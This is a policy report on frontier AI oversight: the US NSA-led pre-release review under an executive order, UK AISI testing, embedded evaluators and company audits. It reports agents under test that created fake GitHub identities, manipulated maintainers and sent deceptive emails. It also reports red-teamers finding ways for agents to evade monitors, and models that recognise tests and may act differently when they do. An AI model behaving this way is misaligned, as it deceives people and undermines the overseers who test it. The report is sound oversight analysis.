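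Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing scheme in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under Section 3, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model exceeds it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, but does not name an agency.

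Developers cannot look up the threshold, so they have to ask about it. The order tells officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. If a company planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, officials could have access from 30 January. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release, so the company could then release the model to everyone on 2 March or in June.

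Some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At UK AISI's pace, 14 days would have allowed little beyond automated tests, and even 30 days leaves little time for a study with volunteers. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the three agencies must consult, which gives NIST, and through it CAISI, some influence over the scheme but not control of it.

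The benchmark is the only test the order requires. The order does not require a written finding or any response to a dangerous result. Its clause against mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits applies only to section 3, so it does not remove any power officials have under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order provides no new funding, and the service said it was unclear what resources the benchmark would have.

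CAISI had already been testing unreleased models under the Trump administration before the order, although the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. The order was new in giving the NSA the central role. In May, Tom's Hardware had expected CAISI's agreements and any new review to run in parallel, but did not know how they would interact. The order does not settle this, and NIST still describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

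### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework close to the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Everyone else has had to rely on what people at or near those meetings told reporters.

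Accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This description is wider than the order in that a national security risk could be biological as well as digital. It is also narrower, because the framework excludes open-weight models and the order did not. The framework also disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

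The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Nolan points out that it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, though Chinese developers were very unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily. American companies that publish weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They face less scrutiny, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

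Officials encouraged companies to submit model versions as close to release as possible. This leaves developers less room to change a model after it is tested, but it also means that officials see the model late, when a delay costs the company most. Several offices take part in the review.

During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and, in Axios' words, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, it would restrict internal deployment, which American federal rules have otherwise not regulated. However, the order requires protection against insider risk when the government holds a model, so the limit may apply to officials or to anyone handling the government's copy. Outsiders cannot tell which without the text.

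Outsiders also don't know who the trusted partners are. A place on the list is commercially valuable because it gives a company access to a powerful model before its competitors. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's June request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 had already involved approving access customer by customer.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner listed the unanswered questions about it in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Neither the October guidance on control incidents nor the public details of a separate voluntary safety accord describe the review. Under that accord, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have set themselves dates for hiring outside auditors and tightening internal controls. They discussed those dates with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration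 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. The public knows that the government reviewed GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to a reporter and called the process "productive".

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

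There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its cyber benchmark, developers could train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose much of their meaning. Publishing a benchmark built from undisclosed software flaws would also reveal those flaws to attackers. Even publishing the threshold could help an adversary infer what American intelligence considers dangerous and, from that, what it can already do.

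None of this explains why the framework is secret. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the procedure, which policymakers had expected to read. The only public defence from an official came from an unnamed person at the White House, who told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The official asserted the government's discretion but named no harm that publication would cause. It is difficult to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the deadlines, the reviewing offices or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner.

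Both supporters and opponents of regulation have criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the rules to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The largest companies heard the rules explained at the White House, but a small developer that has not seen them cannot prepare for them.

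The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the threshold, because nobody else with the relevant expertise could catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model go to partners without review, and the public would see nothing unusual.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as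 they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs.

The government could publish the criteria for partners almost immediately, with little risk to security. Outside assessors would be better than one agency checking itself, because they could find technical errors without exposing the benchmark. But the laboratories depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government, so they would be a weak safeguard against officials who want a particular answer. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the review lasts at most 30 days.

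### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has kept its testing in one civilian body, UK AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. Britain has the larger testing budget although hardly any of the leading developers are British.

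UK AISI gets models by agreement with developers. Microsoft, for example, announced a deal with it alongside the CAISI agreement in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Like CAISI, UK AISI tests for cyber and biological dangers. It also tests for loss of control, including models that sabotage work or act against instructions. GPT-6 Astra carried out its simulated supply-chain attacks in these loss-of-control tests.

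The UK institute publishes much more than its American counterpart now does. It has released results for named models, accounts of its methods, and Inspect, its software for running tests, which anyone can download. It also reported its own worst known failure, the 19 unsanctioned actions by agents under test, and named the two models responsible. It attributed the total to a few connected behaviours: the agents had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, manipulated the maintainers of real projects and sent deceptive emails. Nolan notes that the institute's researchers still did not fully understand why the models moved on to real targets.

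The institute depends on goodwill and had reasons to keep this quiet, since it embarrassed two developers as well as the institute itself. Publishing it gave other testers a useful warning. The institute's openness has limits, since its fuller account of Astra came too late for customers deciding on the first day whether to adopt the model.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, months before they published their first joint evaluations. Cooperation has since become less certain. The Trump administration asked American companies not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, then changed its mind. In August, Axios could not determine whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the new framework. Conner was still asking in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

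If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", an American company following the framework might give the institute a model only after the American review, up to 30 days later. UK AISI might then have just a few days to test it before public release. If the framework bars foreign governments altogether, the institute could test participating companies' covered models only once customers had them.

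### How the two systems compare

| | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 framework | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury, CISA and White House officials | Science and technology department |
| Risks | Cyber, biological, chemical | Cyber in the order; "national security risks" in the leaked framework | Cyber, biological, loss of control and others |
| Open-weight models | Can test them after release | Excluded, according to leaks | Can test them after release |
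| Time before release | No published minimum | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Varies by model |
| Results | No public model reports since June 2026 | No duty to publish | Often published, sometimes weeks after release |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both governments examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The public eventually got detailed British results on the simulated supply-chain attacks, along with the testers' doubts about them, but only Altman's one-word description of the American review. The NSA may have learned more than UK AISI did, since it can use secret knowledge of real attacks, but nobody outside the government can judge whether the NSA's test was serious.

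The British system covers a wider range of dangers and lets other researchers criticise its work. The American system should be better at judging how a model would perform against a well-defended target, because its testers know more about real operations. The British approach is more useful to the public at present, because a finding that stays inside government protects people only if officials act on it, and the June order does not require them to.

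A company can refuse testing by either government, but refusing the US government is riskier because it buys AI systems and has other powers over American developers. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and in June the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. The UK government lacks this leverage over companies based in California, so UK AISI has to make its testing useful to them, mostly by finding flaws they missed.

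## Private evaluators and audits of whole companies

The government tests of GPT-6 Astra could show how the model behaved in a simulated network, but not whether OpenAI protected the model's weights from thieves, what its staff were using the model for, or whether the people who approved the release had read the worst results. These questions call for an audit, an outside check of whether a company's practices match its own commitments, a standard or the law. So far, private evaluators, mostly small non-profits, are the outsiders attempting such checks, and they have only recently begun to work inside the companies.

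### How a sound model test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to audit the company as a whole, so that no one mistakes a correct finding about one part of it for a finding about all of it. They call this mistake an abstraction error.

Testing a company's best-known model can leave other risks unexamined. The company may also run research versions, versions adapted for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions, any of which could be riskier than the model tested. The results can also go out of date without any change to the model, for instance if an engineer later relaxes a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once a developer builds it into software that lets it use many tools over a long task. A company may also guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, in which case a thief could run the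 model without its filters. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

An auditor examines computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company cannot account for how its chips were used, it may have lost track of its own work, or it may be hiding a training run. Governance covers who makes decisions, who writes the safety documents and what pressure those people are under. Knowing this helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else the company provides.

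### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor can find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. By contrast, the access levels AL1 to AL3, described earlier, cover only what a developer gives to someone testing a model.

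| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Other systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
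| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to several systems; samples of logs; records of chip use and release decisions; staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs, problems in areas the auditor did not sample, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model; training, releases and major decisions as they happen; any relevant employee | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties |
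| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and tests of the chips, by several separate teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even supposing it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-1 was the highest level any audit had reached when Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026. Most outside evaluators at the time had the same access as ordinary customers, and few looked at how a company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first audits to reach AAL-1. At this level, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that customers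 use the same model it examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The obstacles to AAL-3 are partly technical. To conclude that a company has no secret training runs, an auditor needs a complete account of what its chips did, with cryptographic proof that nobody altered the records. A government would need the same check to verify a compute report, and nobody can yet do it reliably at the scale of a frontier developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a protected computing environment in which a tester and a developer can each keep secrets from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use. AAL-3 also assumes that someone other than the company pays the auditor and that an oversight body can inspect the audit.

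AAL-4 would require chips that can produce proof of what they have run, and inspectors who take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision it being used, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. These dates look optimistic, since Brundage and colleagues also expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and the most ambitious assessments announced by November 2026 fell short of AAL-2 in important ways.

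Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for the companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. A $1 million audit would cost less than 1% of the $140 million in chip time for the 29-day training run described earlier.

Audits are hard to keep up to date. A company's governance changes slowly enough to review once or twice a year, but a new training run or a serious incident needs its own review, and filters can change any day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when any of them changes materially.

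### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who connects to a model from outside cannot see the live systems where a company's own AI agents work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access comparable to that of an employee who does similar safety work, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in banks and meat plants. Working on site can also be more secure for the company because sensitive files don't have to leave the building.

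METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

The next one followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't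 look independent at all* (2026).

A separate exercise at OpenAI gave clearer results. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers from the same organisations spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. Testing through a customer's connection would probably not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

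In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The AI commentator thezvi collected the terms of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

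| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
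| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

This is a great improvement for Apollo on three days with Astra. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tough tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo can use training data, records of interventions, and behaviour that the monitors flagged, none of which a tester could reconstruct from a model's answers.

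The assessors still have much less access than an employee does. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. thezvi's criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments seems more important. The projects study models, training and monitoring in unusual depth but leave out much of what an auditor of the whole company would examine.

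One of Apollo's terms is also closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Apollo may not publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some of the most useful evidence is included.

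Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. The company would have to give a specific reason each time it refused access. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details before publication, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

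### What the EU, Illinois and the White House ask for

OpenAI volunteered for these assessments, but companies also face outside demands for independent checks. The oldest of the three main demands is in the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that follow its safety chapter must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the developers' own evaluations.

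The Code allows two exceptions to the duty to get outside evaluation. A developer can skip it for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. It can also go ahead if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it makes the duty weakest when many developers want to release models at once. Even in full, the duty only requires tests of a model and doesn't extend to an audit of the company.

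Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 2028. The auditor must determine whether the company complied with the law's requirements for such developers. One of these is to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them.

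This is the most significant of the three demands because it makes an audit of the company compulsory. But the audit checks compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a company can choose its own risk thresholds, as in California, an auditor could truthfully report that it complied with the law while following a weak framework. The word "retain" also means that the company hires the auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadlines and the least legal force. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

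1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

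The design is sensible because a bad finding would reach directors who do not run the company, and the outsiders would examine controls as well as models. However, Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. It also creates no legal duty. Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

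The accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

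The order of these steps is awkward because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards that an auditor would normally measure them against. Good auditors might use that month to press for better standards, but a company could also meet the deadline by hiring someone and leave the scope of the work for later.

OpenAI appears to be the only signatory so far to have named outside assessors and linked them to the accord. It cited the accord when it announced the four embedded assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments plausibly count under the accord, since it accepts an "auditor or evaluator" and Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards can detect subversion. The same wording would let a less willing company count a short model test by an evaluator as its external audit.

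### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence demandingly in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Evaluators must be able to form and publish their own judgements without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure, and to keep running and repeating their tests over time. In the 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises they examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding and access to models never achieved more than partial independence.

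The African projects had much tighter budgets than METR does, but METR's position at OpenAI is similar in that it can decide what to look for in the training run, while OpenAI supplies the models, records and computing power and will decide whether METR comes back.

Payment creates a second kind of dependence. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, rules out fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client who may hire someone else next year. Rules for other kinds of auditor often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be almost impossible to meet in frontier AI. A firm that divided its time equally among the accord's six signatories and had no other clients would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other kinds of work, or regulators would have to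 accept a higher limit.

Many current evaluators are non-profits, which reduces commercial pressure but does not solve the problem of funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire does work that may be valuable but resembles consulting more than auditing, because its assessment mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

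Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when auditors also sell consulting to their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The same law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

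Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

The comparison has limits. Accountants had detailed accounting rules long before 2002, so the new board could tell a bad audit from a good one, whereas AI auditors are still working out what to measure. Companies also still pay their own financial auditors, so the history supports closer supervision of auditors but does not prove that client payment is harmless. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. A public body could, for example, collect a fee from every large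 developer and assign the auditors itself. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office, so collecting such a fee would not be new. Under the accord, the companies could take a smaller step immediately by letting the independent board committee choose the auditor.

Confidentiality terms have improved a little. OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but under its agreement with Apollo it can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, and not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely allow companies this time, and the delay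 does little harm if there is a firm deadline.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, accusing them of breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements who is right. Balesni has said that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, auditors will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

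AI auditing draws on a small pool of people. METR took part in all the embedded assessments so far and is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's new programme. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit if auditing became standard. Their proposal still deserves consideration, since few others know enough to write one, but lawmakers should hear from people with less at stake before adopting its details.

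Strict waiting periods for people who have left a developer would make the shortage of auditors worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who left recently could still do narrow technical work on an audit under a lead auditor with no such ties. Large accounting or security firms could also partner with specialist evaluators, adding staff and experience with confidential work. But an auditor shared by several developers may carry one company's secrets to another, and the fewer auditors there are, the more often developers will have to share them.

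### Objections to outside audits

David Sacks, one of Trump's leading advisers on AI, said in a September interview that it was up to developers to ensure their technology was safe. He suggested that fears of harm were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Developers do have the main responsibility for safety, as well as the most knowledge and the power to change their models. An audit leaves that responsibility with them and lets others check whether they have met it. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs are good evidence that a capable company can overlook something important in its own systems. About two weeks after the interview, Trump signed an accord that calls for external auditors.

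Another worry is that evaluators' ideology may bias their findings. Several specialise in the danger that people will lose control of AI, and someone who already expects disaster may see signs of it too readily. Their outlook probably does influence which dangers they study. For example, they pay less attention to emotional dependence on chatbots than to deception or sabotage.

Their published findings are less one-sided than someone with this worry would expect. In the tests described earlier, neither METR nor Apollo drew an alarming overall conclusion about OpenAI's models. The best protection against bias is to let others check the work, which requires published methods and evaluators with different views. A company that distrusts METR could also hire a security firm or an accountant. It could reasonably object to a law that gave one small group a monopoly on evaluations.

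Developers worry that an evaluator working inside the company may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or find misconduct that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues propose separating evaluators from unrelated work, restricting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures reduce the risk of leaks. The legal risk is harder to remove without defeating the purpose of the audit, because a company that could keep every embarrassing finding private would get credit for being audited without facing the scrutiny.

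The most serious objection to audits is that they could create false confidence. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that legislators in California and elsewhere want to make AI audits mandatory while they are still learning about the pitfalls. Outside evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that their science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Their assurance levels would help if auditors printed them prominently, because a customer who read "limited assurance, one system, three weeks" would have less reason to conclude that the whole company was safe.

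## How far the test results can be trusted

An audit report marked "limited assurance, one system, three weeks" still leaves the reader to judge what the tests proved. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Developers preparing a release usually want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, which is much harder than showing that it can.

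Successes need checking too. NIST warns that agents able to run code or use the internet can complete tasks in many unintended ways, so a model may have passed just by finding the answer somewhere. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks increasingly resemble test tasks, so a high score may not carry over to real work. But if testers read the transcripts and rule out cheating, a success is about the strongest evidence a test can give.

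### How much a better set-up adds

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how far scores depend on the test set-up in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run, including everything they read, and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

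| Test set | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
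| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, since every new answer also uses tokens. The averages hide large differences between models. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points there means between one and two more problems solved. The scores credit a model with its best answer even if it later submitted a worse one, so a user who can't check the answers would get less out of the model.

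Repeated attempts at questions on Humanity's Last Exam raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right and by 9.3 points when it was not. Extra attempts with a model would probably help a hacker more than someone trying to grow a virus, because hackers often find out at once whether an attack has worked, while a person growing a virus may wait days for a result that is hard to interpret.

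The team also drew on UK AISI's earlier hacking tests, which matter more for decisions about release. Ten models each had up to 50 million tokens per run on 71 hidden-flag challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. In a longer, 32-step simulated attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. These scores are therefore minimum estimates of what the models could do.

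Trying to find a model's true limit with five runs at each of the 71 challenges, using the full token budget, could take almost 18 billion tokens, and five runs may still be too few. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will fail all five about 77% of the time, yet an attacker who lets it try 100 times will almost certainly get at least one success.

Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss some of the progress from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish scores across a range of budgets. Officials could then see what a criminal with little money and a well-funded group might each get from a model. The request is sensible and would cost little extra once a tester has paid for the longest runs.

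### When a model recognises a test

More tokens do not help if a model behaves differently because its task looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model to sort them. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

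Scores ran from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. All of these models now have successors, which can probably do better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports evaluation awareness in a study of 37 open models, so this awareness is not confined to the leading companies' products.

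These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it raises the possibility unprompted that it is being tested. According to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. It may have recognised tests even more often, because a model can do so without writing it down. Outside testers had only a few days with that model, which left little time to find out how much the suspicions mattered.

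Whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is harder to measure. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, either in a single exchange or in an episode where the model controlled a simulated robot and saw the results of its actions. Where their reasoning could be read, the models suspected a test in 19% of the single exchanges and 6% of the robot episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others.

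If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and the researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the task was a simulated test and that refusing might be right, but went ahead anyway.

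*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises experiments that give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and this changed how models responded to harmful requests. Li and colleagues note that test awareness may also make a model behave worse, because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Since the effect can run in either direction, Apollo, which saw little misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI, which saw a good deal, were both right to be cautious about their results.

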